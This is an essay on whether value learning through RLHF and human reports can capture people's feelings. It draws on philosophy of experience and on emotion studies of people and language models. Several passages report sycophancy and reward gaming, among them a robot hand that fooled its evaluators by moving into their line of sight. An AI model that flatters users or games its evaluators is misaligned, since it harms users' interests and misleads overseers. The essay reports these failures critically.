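# Can an AI Learn to Understand Human Feelings from What People Say? Value Learning from Testimony and How It Fails

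## What value learning is and what it can observe of feelings

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that work out what people care about from what they do, choose and say, and then act on what they learn. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes the challenge in these two parts. Researchers took up the idea because nobody knows how to write human values as a program. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that philosophers cannot even agree on how to paraphrase "happiness" in other abstract words, let alone in code.

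Much of what people care about is how they feel. Here, a feeling is a conscious experience that is pleasant or unpleasant to the person who has it, and its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. A value learner never observes feelings themselves, so it has to rely on reports. A report is anything a person says, rates or chooses that counts as evidence of how she feels or what she wants.

Suppose Ruth quarrels with a close friend and writes to a chatbot late that evening, still upset. The chatbot shows her two replies and asks which she prefers. In reply A, it tells her she was right, her friend behaved badly and she deserves better people. In reply B, it offers sympathy, asks what the friend might have meant, and suggests ringing the friend in the morning. Ruth picks A and gives it a thumbs up. From this exchange, the developers can train on her message, the two replies and her clicks.

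### Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings

In a demonstration, the learner watches a person do something. A system with a record of Ruth ringing her friends after earlier quarrels could infer that she values keeping them. Researchers call inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and its limits need a separate discussion. A comparison takes less effort, because the person only has to pick one of two outputs. In a rating or a statement, she gives a number or a sentence about a single item. For example, in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked people to rate 50 actions from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and used the ratings as the reward for a program learning which actions to take.

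These look like quite different kinds of data, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover them. Treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, and match each option to some behaviour $\psi(c)$ of the machine. If $r$ is the reward, a number for how much the person wants a given behaviour, then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

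$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. At zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. The set $C$ has two members in a comparison, while in a demonstration it contains everything the person could have done instead. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" stands for all the routes that avoid the water. The learner starts with a range of guesses about $r$ and, after each choice, uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the guesses that made that choice likely. The framework is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an emergency stop.

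This formula has no term for feeling. If Ruth felt any relief at reading A, it can enter only by making her more likely to click A. The inference also depends on the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may get an unstated set wrong and so infer the wrong reward. Even when the set is explicit, Ruth's click gives no direct information about a third reply she would have liked better than either.

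### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers use people's comparisons to train modern chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text, and train it on questions with good answers until it replies to what a user asks. They then sample several replies to the same message and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for each reply. Finally, the chatbot produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

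The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and $\beta$ set to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average loss, $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$. If Ruth chooses A, the loss is 0.31 when the model scores A one point above B and 1.31 when it scores A one point below. Training on her choice raises A's score relative to B's. The formula is also used outside chatbots. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to judgements about stretches of an agent's behaviour, with ties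 as a third possible answer.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change it, so the scale has no fixed zero. Ruth can therefore produce the same data whether she found A comforting and B perfectly fine, or found both replies hurtful and A slightly less so. Lambert makes a similar point about quality, that the chosen answer is often just the less bad of the two.

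The chatbot's policy is the rule by which it picks a reply to each message. Developers train the policy to maximise expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the policy $\pi_0$ that they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL measures how far the new distribution of replies is from the old one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the old probability of each reply by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$. Suppose A and B were equally likely at first, and A's reward is one point higher. With $\tau$ at 1, the new policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the 73% of choices that went to A. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so B almost never appears,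 although 27 people in 100 preferred it. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a moderate preference among users into something the chatbot does almost every time.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Lambert sees RLHF's main influence in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify. In one of his examples, which is similar to Ruth's case, a user panicking about a presentation gets either a curt reply or a warm one, and no program can check which reply made the user feel better.

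### Feeling, emotion, preference and welfare

Ruth's happiness, her wishes and her good differed that evening, so the reward $r$ cannot stand for all three at once.

Ruth's feeling is the hot, unpleasant state she is in, and then the relief when she reads A. Her emotion, in the functional sense, is distinct from that feeling. Sotala draws on appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that an emotion begins with an evaluation of the situation and triggers responses that prepare a person to act on it. Sadness, for example, follows the judgement that something is lost for good, and makes people give up a pursuit that would waste their effort. Ruth's anger involves the judgement that her friend wronged her, and it keeps her attention on the friend's faults. It may still influence her while she washes up and feels little. One can describe an emotion in this sense by its causes and effects, without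 saying what it is like to be angry.

A preference is simpler than either. The standard definition, which Sotala criticises, treats it as a function that takes the state of a person and the world and returns her choice. Economists find this useful because it lets them predict choices without knowing the reasons. Ruth prefers reply A. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, and philosophers dispute whether that consists of feelings, satisfied preferences or something further. On any of these views, it covers more than one evening. Reply A soothes her and she clicks on it, but it also feeds her anger and may end the friendship. Even someone who thinks welfare consists only of pleasant feeling can accept this, since a month of missing a friend can outweigh an hour of relief.

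Ruth may also keep asking for more replies like A without enjoying them. Sotala cites research that finds separate neural processes for wanting and liking, and proposes that a value learner should give more weight to what people like. He calls the proposal a preliminary conjecture. A click also doesn't show whether wanting or liking produced it.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term "preferentist" for treating preferences as an adequate stand-in for values, and they find this assumption in both RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a record of choices leaves out the reasons and values behind them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise describes RLHF as substituting preferences for values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences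 bundle values together with other signals. Ruth's click, for example, could reflect relief, loyalty to her own side of the story, and the fact that A was shorter.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) holds that people's choices and interests frequently diverge, but its examples, such as preferring flattery to truth, are things users might do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) has data on a related question. Users requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet they sometimes picked the answer with more errors, perhaps because they did not notice them. Either way, training on those choices could make a model less truthful than the users said they wanted.

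Ruth's click doesn't measure how she feels, but there is still a case for respecting her choice. She knows her friend, unlike the developers, and a chatbot that overrode her choices for her own good would need a better way of knowing what is good for her than anyone has demonstrated.

### From the feeling to the policy

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes a person's true experienced well-being, written $R^{\star}$, as the thing to optimise. It notes that no system can observe $R^{\star}$ directly, so the system has to estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language.

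Even if the chatbot had experiences of its own, they would not give it access to Ruth's. Ruth's sister certainly has feelings, and she still has to infer what Ruth feels from Ruth's voice and face and from her own memory of earlier quarrels. That evidence is far richer than a click, and the sister's own quarrels may help her interpret it. The evidence from a heart-rate monitor would also be indirect, because somebody first has to learn which readings go with which feelings, and the obvious way to learn that is to ask people. Researchers who study possible feelings in AI systems face the same difficulty. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) assumes that language models have a welfare to measure, then checks whether their words and choices agree. It also has to assume that the choices do not merely reflect a tendency to please humans.

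So whatever a chatbot learns about Ruth's feeling passes through a chain that runs from the feeling to her introspection, her report, the dataset, the reward model and then the policy. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the early part of this chain as $y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon)$, where the feedback $y$ depends on the human $\mathcal{H}$, the example $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$. The reporting function, the rule by which a feeling becomes a report, is part of $f$, and developers usually do not know this function.

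People have to identify their feelings through introspection before they can report them. Suppose Ruth is angry, tired, and ashamed of something she said to her friend. If she notices only the anger, her report will not mention the shame.

Then she has to report what she has noticed using the buttons on the screen. A comparison does not record how strongly she prefers A, and this can hide a reply's value. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of output is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but she recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. The second kind has an average recognised value of 4, yet it loses 60% of the comparisons. Similarly, a reply that always soothes a little could beat one that occasionally helps a great deal. People also judge only what they can see. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe,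 evaluators watched flat images of a robotic hand learning to grasp an object, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it. Ruth has a similar limit, because she rates the reply without being able to see what will happen next week.

Developers lose more information when they turn reports into a dataset. An early Anthropic project let evaluators mark their preference on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, then reduced it to a binary signal for the reward model. Often the label comes from a hired evaluator who reads a message like Ruth's and picks a reply. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes the message should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Reply A flatters Ruth, and an evaluator would be harder to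 flatter, but Ruth is the one upset about a quarrel, and she knows how the reply made her feel. Evaluators also disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips between two options. Standard methods treat the disagreement as noise, so the reward model learns the majority's preferences.

The reward model then has to generalise from these labels to replies that nobody has judged. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), current methods often learn features that correlate with the feedback instead of its causes. If upset users tended to like replies that opened with "That sounds really hard", the model may learn to score the phrase itself highly. Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward models can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data, so better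 labels would not fully fix this.

The last link is the policy, which is trained to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies it scores highly by mistake. The policy also affects later comparisons. When developers collect new comparisons on the chatbot's latest replies, features that the reward model overrates appear more often and those it underrates disappear, so once the chatbot stops writing replies like B, users can no longer choose them.

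## What it means to understand a feeling

People mean different things by "understanding" a feeling. They may mean recognising it and predicting what it will make someone do, explaining where it came from and what it leads to, or knowing what it is like to have it. Ruth's sister and a psychologist who had read the chat log could therefore both be right if they said they understood how Ruth felt after the quarrel.

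### Recognising, explaining and knowing what it is like

Someone recognises a feeling when she can tell from the evidence that a person has it. Suppose a developer trains a program on thousands of messages that readers have marked as angry or sad. From Ruth's wording alone, the program may mark her message correctly and even predict that she will pick reply A. But it has no model of why she is angry, so it couldn't predict whether she would calm down if she learned that her friend had been ill that week.

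Someone who can explain Ruth's anger knows that it rests on her judgement that her friend wronged her, so news that excuses the friend should weaken it. People can be very good at explaining feelings they have never had. *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) gives the example of Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has never gone to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans and uses moral philosophy and psychoanalysis to make sense of what they went through. She clearly knows a great deal about soldiers' feelings, but a veteran could still tell her that she doesn't know what combat is like.

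Knowing what a feeling is like means being familiar with how it feels to the person who has it. Someone can have this familiarity without being able to explain the feeling. Ruth might wake up miserable, know exactly how the misery feels, and have no idea what caused it.

### The sceptical argument

Many people suspect that a machine could never really understand grief or joy, however well it wrote about them. One way to turn the suspicion into an argument is this:

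1. To understand a feeling, one has to know what it is like.
2. To know what a feeling is like, one has to have had it, or something close to it.
3. An AI system has had neither the feeling nor anything close to it.
4. So an AI system cannot understand the feeling.

The conclusion follows from the premises. People already apply premise 2 to each other, for instance when a bereaved person tells a well-meaning colleague that he can't know what it's like. But there are serious objections to each of the three premises.

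### What a doctor or a friend needs

A doctor who has never had a migraine can treat a patient who has one every week. She has to tell a migraine from a stroke, know what tends to set it off and which drugs relieve it, and find out how badly it disrupts this patient's life. She can learn all of that from textbooks and patients. If the patient says the light from the window is unbearable, the doctor can draw the blind even if she has never found light unbearable herself.

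Having had migraines might help the doctor. She might think of closing the blind before the patient asked, or be quicker to believe that the pain is as bad as the patient says. It could also mislead her if her own migraines had been mild. Either way, her experience matters here as a source of facts about the patient, and she could have got those facts from someone else. Premise 1 therefore looks false in the sense of "understand" we normally use for doctors.

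Friendship is a harder case. A friend who rings Ruth needs to judge what would hurt her and when to stop talking, which again takes recognition and explanation. But Ruth may also want the company of someone who has been through the same thing. If so, she wants a friend who knows what it is like, and accurate predictions can't replace that. *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of emotion in AI by Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), cites a related warning from Sherry Turkle that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship".

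Even so, people accept comfort from friends who have not shared their loss, and can resent a friend who claims to know just how it feels. Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) discusses the charge that it is arrogant to claim such knowledge after merely reading a novel or listening to testimony. A friend who tells Ruth "I can't imagine what this is like for you" may still understand her rather well.

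A sceptic could reply that the doctor understands migraines only in a limited sense, because real understanding means knowing what they feel like. The sceptic can use the word that way, but then premise 1 is true by definition, and the conclusion is much weaker because it no longer implies that an AI system can't tell when someone is suffering or work out what would help.

### Whether one has to have had the feeling

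The best-known support for premise 2 is a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned all of completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including the causes and effects of every brain state, from lectures on a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red.

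Jackson used this to argue against physicalism, the view that all truths are physical truths, although he later became a physicalist. Even if we set that dispute aside, the case may be a problem for a value learner. Before her release, Mary can explain everything that happens when someone sees a tomato, but she doesn't know what seeing red is like. If grief is like red in this respect, a system could read every account of grief ever written and still not know what grief is like.

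#### The ability hypothesis

David Lewis accepted that Mary learns what red is like, but denied that she learns a new fact. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, holds that knowing what an experience is like consists of the abilities to recognise it, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. For example, someone who has tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, can easily predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Philosophers call this view the ability hypothesis. Lewis credits the idea to Laurence Nemirow, whose version mentions only the ability to imagine the experience.

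Lewis illustrates this with a machine that has two parts. One stores what people tell it and can reason from it. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown, which it uses to recognise the pattern later. If someone gives the machine a complete description of a pattern it has never been shown, it has all the information about the pattern but can't recognise it, because neither part turns descriptions into templates. Once someone shows it the pattern, it gains an ability but no new information. Lewis suggests that people might be rather like this machine.

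If he is right, premise 2 describes a limitation of human minds that other minds need not share. Lewis allowed that even a person might get the abilities another way, such as through future neuroscience. An engineer could presumably give his machine a part that builds templates from descriptions.

Imagination is more of a problem. When Ruth imagines losing her friend for good, it hurts a little. Cath treats such imagining as sharing some of the felt qualities of the real experience, to varying degrees. If the ability to imagine grief requires that, a system without feelings lacks the ability, and the ability hypothesis doesn't exempt the system from premise 2. If a simulation that gives the right predictions is enough, the system might have the ability. I don't think the Vegemite example settles which is right, since a person predicting whether she would want more both simulates the experience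 and feels some of it.

Other philosophers reject the ability hypothesis. Earl Conee, whose objection Cath discusses, imagines a Mary with no visual imagination. While she stares at her first tomato, she surely knows what seeing red is like, yet she can't imagine it. For Conee, knowing what an experience is like requires only having it and noticing it. Nemirow answered that when we credit people with this knowledge, we assume they can also imagine the colour. Cath finds the answer weak because it shows only that people who have the knowledge normally have the ability too. He suggests a compromise: noticing explains what Mary knows while she looks at the tomato, and the abilities could explain what she knows afterwards. If Conee is right about what Mary knows while she looks, no description could give that knowledge to a system without experiences.

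#### The bat and the missing shade

Mary has a human brain, but Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, chose an animal whose main sense is unlike any of ours. Most bats find their way by sonar, using the echoes of their shrieks. Nagel can try to imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, but this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does. He argues that he can't learn what it is like for the bat by adding to his own experience or taking things away from it.

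Nagel treats understanding what it is like to be someone else as a matter of degree. Even our understanding of other people is partial, and it gets worse as they get less similar to us. In a footnote he mentions blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking or by tapping a cane, and suggests that someone who knew what that was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He also imagines Martians who study humans. They might be unable to conceive of what it is like to be human, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing specific to conceive of. An AI system without experiences would be even less equipped to understand us than these Martians if, as Nagel seems to suppose, they have experiences of their own.

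David Hume's missing shade of blue helps show how close "something close" has to be. Hume described a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays the shades out in order, the man will notice a gap, and Hume thought he could fill it from his own imagination. This conflicted with Hume's general view that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. The example depends on the man knowing the shades on either side of the gap, so it doesn't help Mary, who has seen no colours. Cath considers the possibility that some simple experiences, perhaps including seeing red, have no internal structure, which would leave nothing to build them from.

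Many feelings that matter to people have parts, which makes them easier to understand at least partly. Cath gives the example of an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has dealt with badly injured people and seen others in shock. When she reads a soldier's memoir, she can use her memories as samples and judge that war must feel partly like *this*. Cath calls her knowledge silver. Gold knowledge draws on one's own experience of the feeling itself, and bronze knowledge draws on no relevant experience, only on sources such as testimony and theories. Testimony can pass on bronze knowledge directly, and it can also guide someone with the right memories towards silver.

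Bronze knowledge can be better or worse. Someone who has studied soldiers' guilt and also the elation they sometimes feel in combat knows more about what war is like than someone who has studied only the guilt. A learner without feelings could therefore keep improving for a very long time but would never reach silver. On Cath's view, it would know in part what war is like. Premise 2 is then false for partial knowledge but true for the kind people usually mean by "you had to be there".

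#### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul applies the same idea to decisions. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like before having it, and her main example is having a first child. Suppose a childless woman tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like for her and comparing it with life without children. Paul argues that this isn't a rational way to decide, because the woman doesn't know what parenthood is like and so can't assign it even an approximate value.

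Cath replies that the argument depends on using "know" in two senses. Only parents have gold knowledge of parenthood, but it is doubtful that anyone needs gold knowledge to estimate roughly how good parenthood would be. If silver or bronze knowledge is enough, the woman may already have some from babysitting or talking to parents. This seems right about the woman, but it is less reassuring about an AI system, because babysitting gives her feelings to draw on and the system may have none.

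### Whether AI systems have feelings

Premise 3 assumes that AI systems have no feelings. Li and colleagues distinguish recognizing emotion, which many systems already do, from what they call artificial emotion, where emotion-like states inside a system affect its decisions. In one of their examples, humanoid robots with battery sensors become more cautious as their power runs down. This caution developed because running out of power would stop the robots from finishing their tasks, not because anyone programmed in a state called anxiety.

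Li and colleagues add that a state like this need not involve feeling anything. Philosophers disagree about whether it could. Lewis thinks that a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how pain feels, and his own theory is based on the state's causal role and physical make-up. On a view like his, evidence about a machine's inner workings bears directly on whether it feels anything. Nagel objects that one could ascribe the same functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He concedes that such robots may be impossible, but says analysing the concept of experience could never show that they are.

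Asking the system doesn't settle the matter either. A chatbot trained on human writing can produce sentences about loneliness whether or not it feels lonely, and Li and colleagues say that no current system can truthfully report its own emotional states. So premise 3 may well be true of today's systems, but nobody can assert it as confidently as the argument requires.

Rejecting it wouldn't help value learning much, because an AI's feelings could be very different from ours. If the robot's caution felt like anything, the feeling would be about a battery, and it might have little in common with Ruth's fear of losing a friend. Li and colleagues also describe ways a model could discover emotional dimensions of its own that have no names in human language.

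Such a system would still have to find out which of its feelings, if any, matched Ruth's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Qualia* (2019) mention a variant of Mary called Marianna, who sees arbitrarily coloured objects before she sees the outside world. She can imagine colours and sort things by them, but she doesn't know which colour other people see when they look at the sky. An AI with feelings could be in the same position with the word "grief", and a wrong match could do more harm than having no feelings to match. Cath borrows a case from Kendall Walton in which Emily imagines exploring a cave, starts to panic, and judges that Oscar, who is really in the cave, feels like *this*. Emily is relying on Oscar's mind being similar to hers. If Oscar loves caves, her panic misleads her. A system whose mind differed from Ruth's far more than Emily's does from Oscar's would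 have even less reason to trust this method.

### What value learning needs

Recognizing a feeling is enough for some tasks. A reward model only has to predict which reply Ruth will choose, and a program that directs people in distress to a helpline mainly has to detect the distress.

Choosing what to do for Ruth also requires explaining her feelings. A system that had learned only which phrases people like when they are upset would miss that reply A also feeds her anger. Li and colleagues complain that models trained with RLHF "never experience" whether their comforting replies help. Such a system lacks evidence about how Ruth got on afterwards, and developers could collect some by asking her a week later. Having feelings would not give the system this evidence, just as Ruth's sister cannot tell from her own feelings whether a reply helped Ruth.

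If a chatbot told Ruth it had been through the same thing, that would be true only if it knew what her feeling is like. Few tasks in value learning require such claims, and a chatbot can offer sympathy without them.

The main dispute is over whether a learner without feelings can weigh one feeling against another. To compare an hour of relief with a month of missing a friend, it has to estimate how good or bad each is. If Paul is right that one can't value an experience without knowing what it is like, the learner can't do this itself. It could instead defer to people. Someone who has had both migraines and toothache can say which was worse, and the learner can adopt her ranking without having had either, much as the doctor does. A defender of Paul could answer that Ruth may differ from the people who supplied the ranking, and that a learner which knows only the order doesn't grasp what makes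 either pain bad. The first point is a reason to ask Ruth herself. The second may be true, but it would take a further argument to show that the learner must grasp this to make good decisions about other people's pain.

Despite his bat example, Nagel had some hope for description. He ends "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" by proposing that we develop new concepts that would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who could never have them. He rejected comparisons such as "Red is like the sound of a trumpet", and expected any description of sight to reach a limit eventually for a person blind from birth. But he thought description might convey the structure of an experience even where it did not convey its quality. Valence might be part of that structure, since people can convey that one pain was worse than another without conveying what either was like.

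## What can be learned about a feeling without having had it

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, but they hear about it from everyone around them and see other people wince. Philosophers could argue, as they do over Mary and the bat, about whether such a person knows what pain is like. Researchers can at least test how that person judges other people's pain.

### People who cannot feel pain

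In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested patients with congenital insensitivity to pain. When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings did not differ from those of a control group who felt pain normally. The patients were also about as likely as the controls to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, their ratings were significantly lower than the controls' and varied more. The clips also upset them less.

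The lack of a reaction may not be the whole explanation, since a description of an injury may not mention one either. Perhaps the descriptions let the patients draw on what people had told them. Someone who has often heard that burns are agony can give a high rating to the words "a burnt hand". If she watches a silent clip of a hand touching a hot pan, she has to work out for herself how much it would hurt.

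Danziger and colleagues also looked at emotional empathy, or how strongly other people's feelings affect a person. It was closely related to judgements of pain among the patients, both from faces and from the silent clips, but not among the controls. They concluded that someone who has never felt pain may greatly underestimate other people's pain when emotional cues are missing, unless she has enough empathy to compensate.

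"Underestimate" here means giving a lower rating than the controls did. That comparison can't establish which group was right about the pain, since the controls could be wrong too. Discover's *Doctors repress their responses to their patients' pain* describes an experiment in which acupuncturists rated the pain in videos of needles at 3 or 4 out of 10, while controls gave an average of 6.5. The acupuncturists could presumably feel needles as well as anyone, and they showed no less empathy in general.

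*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how Danziger's team then scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. According to a popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with their own pain pathways, so the patients' brains should have responded very differently from the controls'. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Danziger says he expected a huge difference but saw the contrary. In both groups, the videos activated the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two areas that researchers had associated with feeling pain oneself.

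The groups did differ in areas along the midline of the brain that help people take another person's perspective. Activity there rose with scores on an empathy questionnaire, but only among the patients. Danziger thinks the patients have to work at something that is partly automatic in other people. His team couldn't measure the amygdala, which is important for processing emotions, so the study doesn't show whether people simulate pain there.

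People who can feel pain probably use their own pain system to some extent when they see others in pain. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) hypnotised healthy volunteers to make their right hands less sensitive to painful heat. The volunteers saw photographs of hands in painful and painless situations, both with and without hypnosis. Without hypnosis, the painful photographs produced stronger responses in the anterior insula and the amygdala. The researchers could not detect this difference when the volunteers were hypnotised. The volunteers only had to press a button when they saw a left hand, so the experiment doesn't show that they thought the hands in the photographs hurt less. Still, it fits with Danziger's results if people with normal pain partly simulate the pain they see, and people without it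 reach many of the same judgements another way.

The patients are an imperfect guide to what a learner without any feelings could do, because they can be sad or lonely. Danziger suggests that they may relate the physical pain they see to their own emotional pain. In Cath's terms, they may have silver knowledge of pain, which a system with no experiences could not have.

### What blind people know about colour

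People blind from birth have to learn about colour from what others say and from their own reasoning. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), describes a common intuition that goes back to the philosopher John Locke. On this view, a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that tomatoes are red but would lack any deeper understanding of colour.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer, Bedny and colleagues, 2021) reports almost the reverse. Blind adults often disagreed about the usual colours of common things such as strawberries, but they understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also made the same predictions as sighted adults about the colours of unfamiliar objects, by considering whether an object was natural or made by people and whether its colour mattered to its function. In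 posts reprinted by the blog New Savanna (2021), the lead author, Judy Kim, argues that people acquire such explanatory theories more readily than arbitrary pairings of objects and colours.

Emma Barratt, who wrote about the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks this knowledge almost certainly comes from language. Kim agrees that language is part of the answer but calls the exact source an open question. Conversation plausibly passes on explanations better than bare facts about colour. A parent might explain that stop signs are a bright colour so that drivers notice them, but sighted people rarely tell each other that strawberries are red, because they can all see it.

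Blind people's knowledge also has gaps in the detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

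Sighted and blind people seem to store what they know about colour differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which both groups judged how similar colours were while researchers scanned their brains. Activity in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related brain areas of blind people reflected how similar the colours were.

If feelings are like colours in this respect, a system that knows them only through language could explain them well and still miss what people seldom say. It could learn from many stories that a person who feels wronged stays angry until she hears an excuse, but it might not learn how quiet Ruth's flat seems after the quarrel if people who have had a similar evening take the quiet for granted and don't write about it.

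### Tests of language models

Language models learn from text written by people who do have feelings. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to rate words and photographs for their emotional content, using the same tasks that psychologists had given people. A typical task was to rate the word "respectful" for happiness from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each task, as if it were 20 participants, and compared its average rating of each item with the human average.

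GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was usually the strongest model. Its ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. On a standard set of words, the correlation was 0.90 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) but only 0.79 for arousal (how calm or agitated it is). In every comparison, a model's 20 runs differed less from one another than the human participants did.

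A correlation can hide the kind of difference Danziger found between his patients and the controls. If a model rated every word one point lower for sadness than people did, the correlation would still be 1. Matching the average can also hide differences between people. If half of a group associated the word "divorce" with grief and the other half with relief, a model that gave a middling rating on every run would match the group's average but no individual's rating.

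Rating single words is also much easier than reading a message like Ruth's. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) reports how nine models did on FACET, a new test with 480 items in English and Chinese. On the emotion-reading items, a model had to choose from a list of 62 labels and scored only if it matched the experts' label exactly. Some items were first-person accounts that expressed the feeling openly. Others described a situation and asked what someone would feel. For example, an 18-year-old walks in while her brother's classmates are laughing at an old home video of her, and the experts' label is shame or embarrassment. Other items were dialogues in which the speaker hid the feeling behind politeness or sarcasm. In one, a wife who has caught her husband deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend offers to leave him and the ex-girlfriend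 to it.

The table gives GPT-5's accuracy and the average over all nine models, calculated from the scores that Lv and colleagues report.

| What the model had to identify | GPT-5, English | GPT-5, Chinese | Nine models, English | Nine models, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A feeling the speaker expresses | 60% | 67% | 51% | 60% |
| The feeling a situation would cause | 55% | 56% | 43% | 48% |
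| A feeling the speaker hides | 32% | 58% | 29% | 47% |

On average, the models did best in both languages when the speaker expressed the feeling. Hidden feelings were especially hard in English, but the test items may be part of the reason. The experts chose the list of emotions with Chinese in mind, and indirect ways of showing displeasure may not translate well. Exact matching also counts near misses as wrong, as in one workplace dialogue where most models answered "grievance" and the experts had "aversion/dissatisfaction". The results include no scores for people, so it is hard to say how often a careful human reader would do better. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

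Lv and colleagues also had the models reply to upset users. Models that read feelings accurately did not always reply well. GPT-5 had the second-highest overall accuracy in English but ranked eighth out of nine for its replies. Kimi K2, a model from a Chinese company, ranked first for its replies, though its accuracy was 47% compared with GPT-5's 54%. In one case, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged a woman's hurt over a forgotten anniversary and then offered her a list of solutions.

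Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these replies and was also one of the nine models being ranked. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several candidates with professional counsellors, and they penalised long replies. The ranking therefore depends partly on that model's judgements and on the length penalty. If the ranking is roughly right, Kimi K2's result matters more for value learning than GPT-5's. A chatbot could seem to understand Ruth very well while reading her feelings less accurately than one with stiffer replies.

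### Agreement with a label

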